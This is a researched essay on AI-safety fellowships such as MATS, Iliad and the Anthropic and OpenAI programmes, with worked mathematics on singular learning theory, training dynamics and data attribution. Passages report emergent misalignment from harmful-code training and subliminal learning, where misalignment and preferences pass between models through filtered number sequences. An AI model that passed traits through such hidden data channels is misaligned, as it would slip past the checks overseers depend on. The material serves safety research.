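prior(w) × exp(−β₁ℓ₁(w) − … − βₙℓₙ(w))

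where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i and βᵢ is how much that example counts, normally 1. Let φ be the model's loss on some question. As βᵢ rises, the posterior average of φ changes at the rate

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

where the covariance is over the posterior. If the weight settings that do well on the example also tend to do well on the question, the covariance is positive, and giving the example more weight reduces the loss on the question.

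For instance, say the posterior is split evenly between two weight settings. The first has a loss of 1 on the example and 3 on the question, and the second has losses of 2 and 5. The covariance between the two losses is 0.5, so counting the example 10 per cent more should lower the average loss on the question by about 0.05, from 4 to 3.95. Counting the example more shifts probability towards the first setting, which has the lower loss on both.

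Murfet and Hoogland suggest using influence functions to study or improve unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. A fellow might look for the training examples with the most influence on that knowledge. Calculating this influence requires samples of weights from around the trained solution, as estimating the LLC does, but it doesn't require retraining the model without each example. One of the suggested theoretical projects is to prove that this sampling converges. A proof would directly help the experimenters, because all three tools depend on the sampling.

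Another suggested project is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful code misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Murfet and Hoogland ask whether researchers can predict what fraction of the training data must be harmful code to cause this.

The free energy formula gives a rough idea of what such a prediction could look like. The model might learn to write harmful code and otherwise behave well, or to behave badly in general. The first, narrower solution fits the mixed data better but could be more complex. Suppose its loss is 0.1 lower on each harmless example and its learning coefficient is 50 higher. With 10,000 examples, the extra complexity adds 50 × log 10,000, or about 460, to its free energy, and it would take about 4,600 harmless examples to offset this. The formula would therefore predict general misbehaviour if more than about 54 per cent of the examples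 were harmful.

These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning a model is not Bayesian learning. A fellow would have to measure the two losses and coefficients in a real model and check whether its behaviour changes at the predicted fraction. Still, the test could clearly show that the prediction is wrong, which is a good quality in a first project for somebody with only a few months.

### What the mentors wanted by 2025

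Murfet and Hoogland now separated applicants by the kind of work they wanted to do. Those interested in experiments needed research experience in some field and experience of machine-learning engineering, at least at the level of ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers. Those interested in theory needed research experience in a subject such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. By default, the mentors looked for publications as evidence of research ability.

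They still did not expect applicants to know SLT, though anyone who passed the first round was supposed to read about it. Most fellows would work in a team of three to five, meet both mentors weekly, and meet at least one of them individually every other week. The mentors would suggest several projects to choose from.

The most likely explanation for the change is that the stream was at first short of people who could run experiments, and later of people who could do research with little help. Timaeus had grown by 2025, so it probably gained less than before from an extra programmer and more from someone who could choose a good question and answer it.

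Another explanation is that reading publications takes less time than marking ten-hour projects, which matters more as applications increase. AI models had also become better at programming, so a take-home task was weaker evidence of what an applicant could do alone. The two calls are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

The later call is better for academic mathematicians. Someone with several geometry papers and little programming experience had a poor chance under the first call but could apply as a theorist under the second. The first call was better for a self-taught programmer with no papers. Theorists still could not avoid experiments entirely, because the mentors expected most projects to involve both theory and experiments.

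### Does coding ability predict good research?

MATS has some evidence about how much programming skill matters, though not for this stream specifically. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis on a separate website from the fellowship's own, examined several cohorts of applications. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score on CodeSignal's general programming test than a randomly chosen rejected applicant 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among admitted applicants, the scores had almost no correlation with how highly mentors later rated them.

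The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. This goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. Mentors rated only the people they had admitted, most of whom could probably program well. In the winter of 2023–24, for example, 40 per cent of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Differences in programming skill may not matter much when nearly everyone in a group is good enough, but that doesn't mean mentors could have ignored the skill when choosing fellows. One mentor that winter rejected an applicant with a perfect score and later wished their applicants had more programming experience.

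Nothing else in the applications predicted success very well either. All the information together explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings are also a crude measure of research, since mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. In the analysis, prompting reviewers to consider an applicant's publication record gave the most consistent signal, which somewhat supports the stream's later approach.

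For the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time before passing them to the streams. About 2,200 people applied, and about 120 received offers. MATS graded the applications with language models, which applicants generally may not use to write their applications. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent.

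This scoring could have worked against mathematicians. In the formula MATS gives, mathematics made up a fifth of the technical execution score and only 7 per cent of the total, while machine-learning engineering made up 17.5 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the streams they had applied to. If the grader judged a geometer's experience to be distant, full marks for research would become 30 points out of 50, the same as a machine-learning researcher would get with 60 per cent of the marks and no reduction.

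Yet the interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills when they ranked the applicants who reached them. Only about 600 applicants on the empirical track reached that stage, so the central score may have removed some people those streams would have wanted. Applicants could also choose the theory track, which MATS did not score with this formula.

### Neighbouring streams

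MATS's listing for summer 2026 describes seven streams. The closest in subject to SLT is ARC's, which is working on a theory that explains neural networks' behavior in terms of their mechanisms. ARC wants people with a strong background in mathematics. Its fellows work in its Berkeley office and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A mathematician could find this more attractive than a remote stream because several theorists work in the same building.

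Abram Demski also seeks mathematicians for his stream on agent foundations, but only if they can do philosophy. He says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to the product of their philosophical and mathematical skill, and warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to tell which theorems are useful. Nanda takes a practical approach to interpretability in his stream, and chooses problems that researchers can study in today's models. Neither stream is mainly about how networks learn.

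Fellows in earlier cohorts worked on questions close to SLT without using it. MATS's list of papers for summer 2024 includes *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to combine two elements of a finite group, and asked what method the networks had learned. Previous researchers had given conflicting explanations.

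Wu and his co-authors focused on the symmetric group S₅, whose 120 elements are the ways of reordering five objects. They found structure that earlier researchers had missed, including that the networks were approximately equivariant in each input. This means that if a symmetry of the group changes one input, the network's response changes in a corresponding way.

Wu and his co-authors tested the explanation by turning it into a proof that a given network is accurate. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of elements also establishes its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. If researchers have correctly identified the network's method, they should be able to prove the result with less computation. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee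 from the earlier explanations alone.

The other 55 per cent of networks may be accurate too, but the explanation doesn't capture enough of what they do to prove it. This is a strict test, and most interpretability papers have nothing like it. It would also help with Levine's question about whether humans can understand the simplest solutions in the SLT sense, since answering that requires a criterion for understanding.

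### Where MATS fellows go

MATS says on its website that fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years, and that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In January 2026 it put the share working in AI safety or security at about 80 per cent. MATS doesn't say how it calculated either percentage, so the difference between them may mean very little.

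Its 2024 survey is better documented. Richards reported answers from 72 people, 46 per cent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, so 78 per cent worked in alignment. The share among all these alumni would be about 36 per cent if none of those who didn't reply worked in alignment, and about 90 per cent if all of them did.

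Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Alumni chose whether to take part, and according to the selection analysis, those with successful careers were more likely to do so. The survey's breakdown by cohort covers 106 people, about 64 per cent of whom had published something since MATS. The share was about 77 per cent for the cohorts before summer 2025 and 36 per cent for the summer 2025 cohort, which had had little time to publish.

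The employment figures from the same survey are hard to believe. In the breakdown, about 95 per cent of respondents worked at AI safety organizations and about 81 per cent at frontier AI laboratories, so at least three-quarters must have been counted in both categories. The accompanying text gives the share at safety organizations as 50 to 80 per cent or more. It is safer to ignore these figures until somebody explains the categories.

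Respondents also selected ways MATS had helped them, most often better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A fellowship can therefore help people's careers even if their first project fails, which makes employment a poor measure of how much they learned.

MATS reported that 75 per cent of the 36 people in the extension of the cohort in which Murfet and Hoogland first taught had published something, whether a paper, a forum post or a codebase. This figure and the alumni surveys cover all streams together, so they don't show whether the SLT stream's fellows published more or less than others, or whether they kept working on the theory afterwards.

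Not all alumni stay in safety. In its report on the 2024 survey, MATS listed three who described their work as AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them on alignment as well, and the third was at an incubator for safety start-ups. There may be more, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from a safety fellowship.

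## The Iliad Intensive and Iliad Fellowship

MATS fellows have 10 to 12 weeks to learn a subject and produce research on it, so mentors tend to choose people who already have most of the skills. Iliad, which organizes the ILIAD conferences, runs separate programmes for teaching and research. The Iliad Intensive is a full-time taught course that usually lasts a month. The Iliad Fellowship is about three months of mentored research, mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Both began in London in 2026.

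### The residency pilot

The two programmes grew out of a residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* invited mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists to spend six weeks, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers. Stipends ranged from $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely if they had to continue working in an academic job.

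The call listed 35 project areas, many with names that applicants would know from their own subjects. Examples are the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use to describe how randomly jostled particles spread out, and Morse theory, which geometers use to relate the shape of a surface to its peaks, pits and passes. Judging by their titles, at least five areas were about how networks learn, and the organizers marked all five as relatively well developed.

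Residents had to produce a research proposal rather than a result. Iliad would then help them apply to philanthropists and government bodies for another 6 to 24 months of funding. This plan is reasonable for an experienced academic who could start a group, but six weeks is very little time for someone who also has to learn the field. Newcomers can now take the course first, and fellows have about twice as long for research. Neither organization appears to have published how many residents finished a proposal or got it funded.

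### The April course and its successors

The first Intensive took place at LISA in April 2026. According to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants and gave each $5,000 for travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner on weekdays. They worked from 10am to 6pm, with about six and a half hours of learning a day, or about 130 hours over 20 days. Iliad considers that daily amount close to the limit of how long most people can concentrate.

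Each day had its own subject. Three days were about alignment in general, five about learning, four about interpretability and abstraction, five about agents, and three about safety guarantees and their limits. The most similar program is ARENA, but Iliad promised more mathematics and less coding. On the day about reinforcement learning (training by reward), participants could choose between ARENA's programming exercises and a sheet of proofs.

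Iliad planned to run the course every second month, but then scheduled it more often. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* announced additional courses in September, October and November, and *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* (2026) announced three more groups of fellows.

| Programme | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| August Intensive | 10–28 August 2026 | Berkeley |
| September Intensive | 7 September–2 October 2026 | London |
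| October Intensive | 5–30 October 2026 | Berkeley |
| November Intensive | 2–27 November 2026 | London |
| Fall Fellowship | 7 September–4 December 2026 | London |
| October Fellowship | 11 weeks from early October 2026 | London or the Bay Area |
| November Fellowship | 2 November 2026–5 February 2027 | London or the Bay Area |
| December Fellowship | 1 December 2026–5 March 2027 | London or the Bay Area |

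The August course lasted only three weeks and began right after that summer's conference, at the same venue. The allowance for the Intensive has stayed at $5,000. Classes have probably grown, since the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Intensive* listing gives around 35 participants, though an AI model wrote the text. Fellows in the fall cohort get $6,000 a month, which has to cover travel and housing, whereas MATS pays for those separately.

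Iliad justified the extra fellowships by citing the number and quality of its applicants and its view that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Short timelines are a reason to train people quickly, but also to doubt that a mathematician who starts in December will produce useful theory in time. The argument is therefore strongest for fellows whose projects could produce useful results within months.

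The faster schedule may also require more mentors than are available. If all four fellowships keep to their dates, they will overlap in the first days of December.

### What "estimated mathematical strength" measures

In the spring, Iliad said it mainly looked for mathematical expertise, but also for research experience, general competence and motivation. In the autumn announcement, Iliad says only that it will select applicants "on the basis of estimated mathematical strength", though the other qualities may still count in practice.

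Selecting applicants on mathematics makes sense for this course. Participants may first see the Fisher information matrix in the morning and need it for exercises that afternoon, and someone who works through proofs slowly would be lost by the end of the first week.

The estimate itself is rougher. Applicants fill in one form for all the programmes, which takes about ten minutes. One applicant described questions about motivation, career plans and difficult mathematical ideas they had encountered. Iliad planned interviews for the first round, which would reveal more. Degrees and courses are easy to check, but they are better evidence of what somebody has studied than of how well that person copes with an unfamiliar problem.

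The admissions bar in April was not very high. Iliad told one prospective applicant, who had taken university courses in calculus and probability and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got in. A commenter on *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* asked whether a physics degree with some proof-based courses was enough, and was told that it was and that Claude could fill in the rest. Iliad has since warned that competition is increasing.

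Mathematical strength is weak evidence that somebody can program. That matters less here than at MATS, because the course includes a day of machine-learning engineering, with separate morning classes for beginners and experienced participants. Mathematical strength is also weak evidence that somebody can judge which problems matter, which is a bigger concern. An excellent mathematician may prove results about an idealized agent without noticing that the assumptions rule out every system anybody is likely to build. Abram Demski looks for philosophical skill in applicants to his MATS stream partly for this reason.

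The criterion also doesn't predict whether someone will go on to work in safety. One student told Iliad they didn't know whether they would do alignment research later, and Iliad encouraged them to apply anyway. Encouraging undecided students is reasonable for an introductory course, since taking it is a good way to find out. It would be a weaker policy for the Fellowship, which takes a mentor's time.

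Participants who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship. Iliad says it is hard for others to get in without substantial research experience in a mathematical field, though a doctorate isn't formally required. Iliad should learn much more about applicants by watching them work for four weeks than from a form or an interview, but the Intensive shows how quickly they learn known material, not whether they can find a good question of their own.

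### Learning in principle and in practice

Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the April curriculum on 11 May as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that others could study it independently. Lang, who is in charge of the curriculum, wrote his doctorate on AI safety at the University of Amsterdam. The published version has a list of prerequisites and 19 one-day modules, because a day on the alignment field no longer has its own module. The five days on learning progress from what any learner must do to how particular training examples affect a model.

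The first day, "Principles of Learning", covers three barriers to learning. A learner must be able to represent the truth (approximation), tell it apart from noise using limited data (generalization), and find it in a reasonable time (optimization). Overcoming one barrier can make another harder to overcome, because a learner that can represent more functions needs more data or stronger assumptions to choose between them.

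Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations. If it assigns equal probability to every possible function, it can train on a million of these combinations and still do no better than chance on the rest, because every way of filling in the remaining answers fits the data equally well. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorem. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some functions over others before it gets any data.

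Solomonoff induction, which Cole Wyeth taught in Sydney, predicts by averaging over programs, giving each k-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If a k-bit program generates the data, this average gives the data a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, however long the sequence. The learner makes a mistake when it gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, and each mistake at least halves the probability of the whole sequence. The learner can therefore make at most k mistakes, or 1,000 if the program is 1,000 bits long.

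This deals with approximation and generalization but fails completely at optimization, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will finish running.

The second day, "Mysteries of Deep Learning", is about why neural networks seem to get past all three barriers. They generalize despite having enough weights to memorize their data, and SGD finds good solutions in landscapes where it could easily get stuck. Networks with different designs learn similar representations of the world, and language models learn from examples in their prompts without being specifically trained to do so. One hypothesis in the module is that deep learning works by mechanisms similar to Solomonoff induction. The order of the days helps because participants have already seen what an ideal version would achieve and why nobody can run it.

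Lang and colleagues call both days lightning tours. Statistical learning theory alone can fill a graduate course, so participants probably learn only the vocabulary and a few central arguments, which is enough to follow the next three days.

### One day of SLT

The third day covers singular learning theory (SLT). The Intensive teaches the basics before the subjects that use them, whereas the Sydney programme left its talk on the basics until the last week.

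The module starts with several ways to describe degeneracy. A network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ computes the same function with weights (1, 6) as with (2, 3), because both multiply the input by 6. All the settings with a product of 6 lie on a curve.

Another description uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast a model's predictions change as its weights move. The predictions don't change along the curve, so the matrix is zero in that direction. The curvature of the loss is similar, since the loss is flat along the curve and rises on either side.

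These descriptions don't always agree. Suppose the correct product is 0 and both weights are 0. The Fisher information and the curvature are then zero in every direction, even though increasing both weights together changes the function, very slowly at first. SLT's own measure, the learning coefficient, handles such cases because it depends on the volume of nearly optimal settings, not just on slopes and curvatures at one point.

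The module ends with Watanabe's free energy formula. Participants can reach the main result in a day because the module defines the coefficient through volumes and leaves out most of the algebraic geometry. A geometer who wants to prove new theorems will need much more of it, but an experimenter may not.

### A two-layer linear network

The fourth day covers training dynamics, moving from the Bayesian learner to SGD. Its topics include the edge of stability, which Peter Bartlett lectured on in Sydney, and how training favours simple solutions. Lang and colleagues use deep linear networks as an important toy model, and the smallest example is the same network with weights w₁ and w₂.

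Let u be the product of the weights, and s the correct value of u. In a larger network, s would be the strength of a pattern in the data, meaning how strongly some combination of inputs predicts some combination of outputs. Take the loss to be (s − u)²/2. If gradient descent takes very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − u) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − u)

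Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight. If w₂ is close to zero, changing w₁ makes almost no difference to the output, so w₁ hardly moves, and the same is true the other way round. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, u is the square of either one, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population with limited food. While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s. It slows down as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half of s at time

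t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, this is 1.33 for a strong pattern with s = 3 and 3.45 for a weaker one with s = 1. A larger linear network can learn both at once. If the patterns don't overlap and the initial weights line up with them, each follows its own copy of the equation, and the total loss is the sum of their losses.

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Total loss |
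|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.9 |
| 1.33 | about 50% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | over 99.9% | about 50% | 0.13 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0.001 |

So the network learns the patterns in stages, starting with the strongest. Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. If u starts at a millionth, the halfway points move to 2.49 and 6.91, but each pattern still takes as long as before to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

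The stages come from having two layers. With a single weight u, gradient descent would follow du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would be half learned at time t ≈ 0.69, whatever their strength.

Whether the network learns in stages also depends on its starting weights. Suppose that for each pattern w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0. Then w₂ only has to reach about 0.3 to learn the strong pattern and 0.1 to learn the weak one, while w₁ barely moves. Both patterns are half learned at about time 0.007, so there are no separate stages. Researchers call this the lazy regime because the network fits the data with very small changes to its weights. Training from small weights, which have to change a lot, is called the rich regime. The module presents grokking as a possible move from the lazy regime to the rich one.

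The example also helps with the dispute about phase transitions. Many researchers would call the drop in its loss curve a phase transition, but SLT describes transitions that happen as the amount of data changes, and here that amount is fixed. A participant who has studied both kinds on consecutive days should be less likely to confuse them when looking at a loss curve.

Lang and colleagues suggest that understanding such transitions could help researchers detect new capabilities early. For example, between times 0 and 2, the weak pattern's u grows about fifty-fold, from 0.001 to 0.052, but the pattern's share of the loss falls by only a tenth. Anyone tracking u would see the pattern coming well before it had much effect on the loss. It is obvious what to track in this network, but in a large language model, most of the difficulty is in finding the equivalent of u.

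### Tracing behaviour back to data

The last of the five days covers data attribution, the study of how a model would have differed if a particular training example had counted for more or less. The module compares three methods. Classical influence functions treat the trained model as the unique minimum of the loss and calculate how that minimum moves. Bayesian influence functions, one of the tools offered in the SLT stream at MATS, use a distribution over model weights instead of a single setting. Unrolling traces the example's effect through each training step.

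In a simple enough model, all three methods give the same answer. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and estimates the average of 100 numbers. Its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2. The numbers average 0, and one of them is 5. If that number counts for 10 per cent more in the loss, the best w moves by 5 × 0.1/100, or 0.005. The Bayesian method also gives 0.005 if the prior is flat, and so does unrolling if training runs to the end.

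The methods give different results when training stops before reaching the minimum. If w starts at 0 and training stops halfway to the minimum, the extra weight on the example has moved w by only 0.0025. Unrolling would give this value, while the classical method would still give 0.005.

The classical method has a worse problem with degeneracy, because it divides by the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight network, the curvature is zero along the curve of best settings, so the method would have to divide by zero. Engineers can avoid this by adding a small number to the curvature, but the answer may then depend on that number. The Bayesian method doesn't divide by the curvature. This difference gives participants a practical reason to care about the SLT they learned two days earlier.

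### Praise and complaints

Lang and colleagues report that the April participants liked the course overall, would recommend it, and largely thought it offered something hard to find elsewhere. While the course was running, Iliad observed that participants liked exercises, coding and a mixture of activities.

The complaints were about uneven teaching quality and the choice of topics. The teaching was probably uneven partly because around 20 people contributed to a course for 16 participants, so the lecturing style and difficulty may have changed from day to day. Specialists know their subjects well, but somebody has to coordinate their teaching. The range of topics makes some dissatisfaction hard to avoid, since a person who came for neural networks also had to spend several days on idealized agents.

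Lang and colleagues were summarizing feedback on their own program, so they had an interest in how it sounded, but they deserve credit for publishing the criticism. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of learning. Testing participants at the start and end of the month would be more informative, as would counting how many were doing alignment research six months later, which for April's participants is this month.

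Publishing the materials brought outside criticism. One reader objected to the claim, in the agent foundations module's passage on coherence, that any agent that reliably avoids being exploited through a series of bad trades must behave as if maximizing a utility function, which assigns each outcome a single score.

A counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Say it prefers $11 to $10 but can't rank a concert ticket against either. A trader might get it to swap $11 for the ticket and then the ticket for $10, leaving it a dollar worse off. The agent can prevent this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. Yet no utility function describes its preferences, because the ticket would have to be worth exactly as much as both $11 and $10.

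Another commenter accepted the point but replied that the goal in many real tasks, such as making a profit, does rank every outcome. They asked for concrete examples of agents with incomplete preferences that perform well at such tasks and still allow people to shut them down. The objection matters for this kind of course because mathematicians who are new to alignment may trust a theorem's informal summary without checking it. Publication is also a good way to catch this kind of mistake.

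Other teachers have started to use the materials. The Fields Academy, the teaching arm of the Fields Institute, lists the Iliad curriculum among the suggested readings for a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety, alongside Lionel Levine's lecture notes. The organizer of another fellowship, Dovetail, put the curriculum on a reading list and said people really liked it. The materials may therefore reach more mathematicians than the course itself, although people studying alone have no one to mark their exercises or help when they are stuck.

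### Results of the fellowships

The first Iliad Fellowship was due to run from June to August 2026. Iliad does not appear to have published a list of the fellows, their projects or any resulting papers. A month or so after the fellowship's end is early for papers, particularly in mathematics, but a list of projects would show how many fellows worked on SLT or training dynamics and how many on agents or debate.

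The fall fellows are only a month into their projects, and the November and December groups have not started. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship (Fall 2026)* listing, which an AI model also wrote, says that fellows in Berkeley will develop a research proposal for further funding or other research opportunities. If that is accurate, the Fellowship has kept the pilot's goal, and the number of funded proposals will be a better early measure than publications. Fellows would also face more uncertainty than those at MATS, most of whom continue into a funded extension.

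Iliad may produce a proper evaluation. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Technical Research Manager (Iliad Fellowship)* describes a job that includes tracking fellows' progress, assessing the programme's effectiveness and writing reports on it. The job's application deadline was 13 September, six days after the fall fellowship began. By then Iliad had opened applications for three more.

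## Fellowships run by AI laboratories

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the largest fellowship run by an AI laboratory, and it has a longer record than Iliad's. Anthropic launched it in December 2024 and has since taken more than 200 people. One of the programme's best-known papers, on subliminal learning, is about how training shapes behaviour, although the programme does not recruit specifically for the science of deep learning.

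### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who were due to start in March 2025 and work full time for six months. Anthropic wanted mid-career technical professionals who hoped to move into safety research, and aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, so the fellowship was partly a way to expand a successful practice.

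The fellowship now lasts four months, with several cohorts a year. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a month, the stipend is more than two and a half times that of MATS, although MATS also pays for housing and meals.

Applicants go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Mentors then pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must live in the United States, Britain or Canada and already have the right to work there. These rules would exclude many of the academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan who came to the Oxford conference in 2023.

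For those two cohorts, Anthropic named five areas of safety research: scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, and AI welfare. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study how misalignment arises. Anthropic has since added AI security to the list.

None of these areas is specifically for training dynamics or generalization, so projects on those topics have to be listed under another area. Anthropic lists the subliminal learning project under model organisms, for example. One potential mentor, Nina Panickssery, has some experience with singular learning theory (SLT), having measured learning coefficients at the 2023 Melbourne hackathon. But a fellow who wanted to work on SLT would need a mentor willing to supervise it.

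The programme has also grown beyond safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026) lists the same five for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The reinforcement learning workstream could cover how training shapes behaviour, but people also study reinforcement learning to make models more capable.

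Anthropic said in its posting for the May and July cohorts that over 80 per cent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received full-time offers. By autumn 2026 it was saying that over 65 per cent had published work and over 35 per cent had joined the company to work on safety. The later figures can be lower without the programme having got worse, because some people turn down offers, not every paper gets published, and the latest fellows have had little time to publish.

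### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's first safety fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and the fellows are less than a month into their projects. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. According to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), fellows receive $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's, and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Both programmes use Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. It doesn't list how networks learn as a separate priority either.

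### Learning to love owls from numbers

*Subliminal Learning: Language Models Transmit Behavioral Traits via Hidden Signals in Data*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, appeared in July 2025, and Nature published a version in 2026. Anthropic says fellows did the study and names Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model (the teacher) to love owls and then asked it for sequences of numbers. They removed any references to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining sequences. The student then preferred owls too. Anthropic reports that the same method can transmit misalignment, and that it works only if the teacher and student share a base model.

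Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on small open models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each teacher to continue a short sequence of integers and kept only answers made up of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, giving them 30,000 answers for each animal. They then compared how often the student and the original model named that animal when asked for their preference. Students named it reliably more often with both Gemma and Llama, and with Llama they did so almost 100 per cent of the time when the teacher's preference came from a prompt.

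One possible explanation is that the numbers contain hidden references. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to rule this out by having another language model check the data for such references, including 24, a cat's usual number of whiskers, and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. Models trained on the numbers still acquired the preference.

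Hadley and Gultepe tested the explanation differently, by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have masked it if the preference was transmitted through meaningful associations. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal, and that the student can pick it up because it shares those connections.

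### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, towards some trait. For any input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on that input with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ_T.

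The student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

The inner product of the two changes, which is positive if they point partly in the same direction, is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|²

This can't be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. It is zero only if the teacher's step had no first-order effect on its outputs for that input. If the teacher took its step to reduce some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order, even if the input is unrelated to the trait.

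For example, if a model has two weights and one output, and J is (1, 2), a teacher step of (0.03, −0.01) raises the teacher's output by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.001, 0.002). The inner product of the two steps is 0.00003 − 0.00002 = 0.00001, which is positive even though the student's second weight moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

Now suppose the student started from different weights and has derivatives (1, 4), with the same gap of 0.01 to close. It takes the step (0.001, 0.004), whose inner product with the teacher's step is 0.00003 − 0.00004 = −0.00001. The student gets closer to the teacher's output on this input but moves against the teacher's step, so the guarantee requires that both start from the same weights.

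The theorem also requires small steps and covers only the student's first one. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement and points out that a teacher that has moved further from the start gives a clearer signal, but a student may be less able to follow that signal over many steps. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the result for networks with two separate sets of outputs. They find that the exact guarantee fails over many steps because the weights drift and the teacher's other training examples interfere, though they argue that part of the alignment survives.

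Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first training step. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that were not used in training. A second network, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the first network's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on digits, it classified them correctly 55 per cent of the time on average across 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

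The student's steps were nearly at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But 78 per cent of the steps pointed slightly in that direction, and their effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that lay in that direction, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem is what matters in this network, although accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

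### The argument in language models

The theorem applies less clearly to language models. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the teacher has taken no training step for the student to follow. It fits better when the researchers fine-tune the teacher to have the preference, and the student picks up the preference in that case too.

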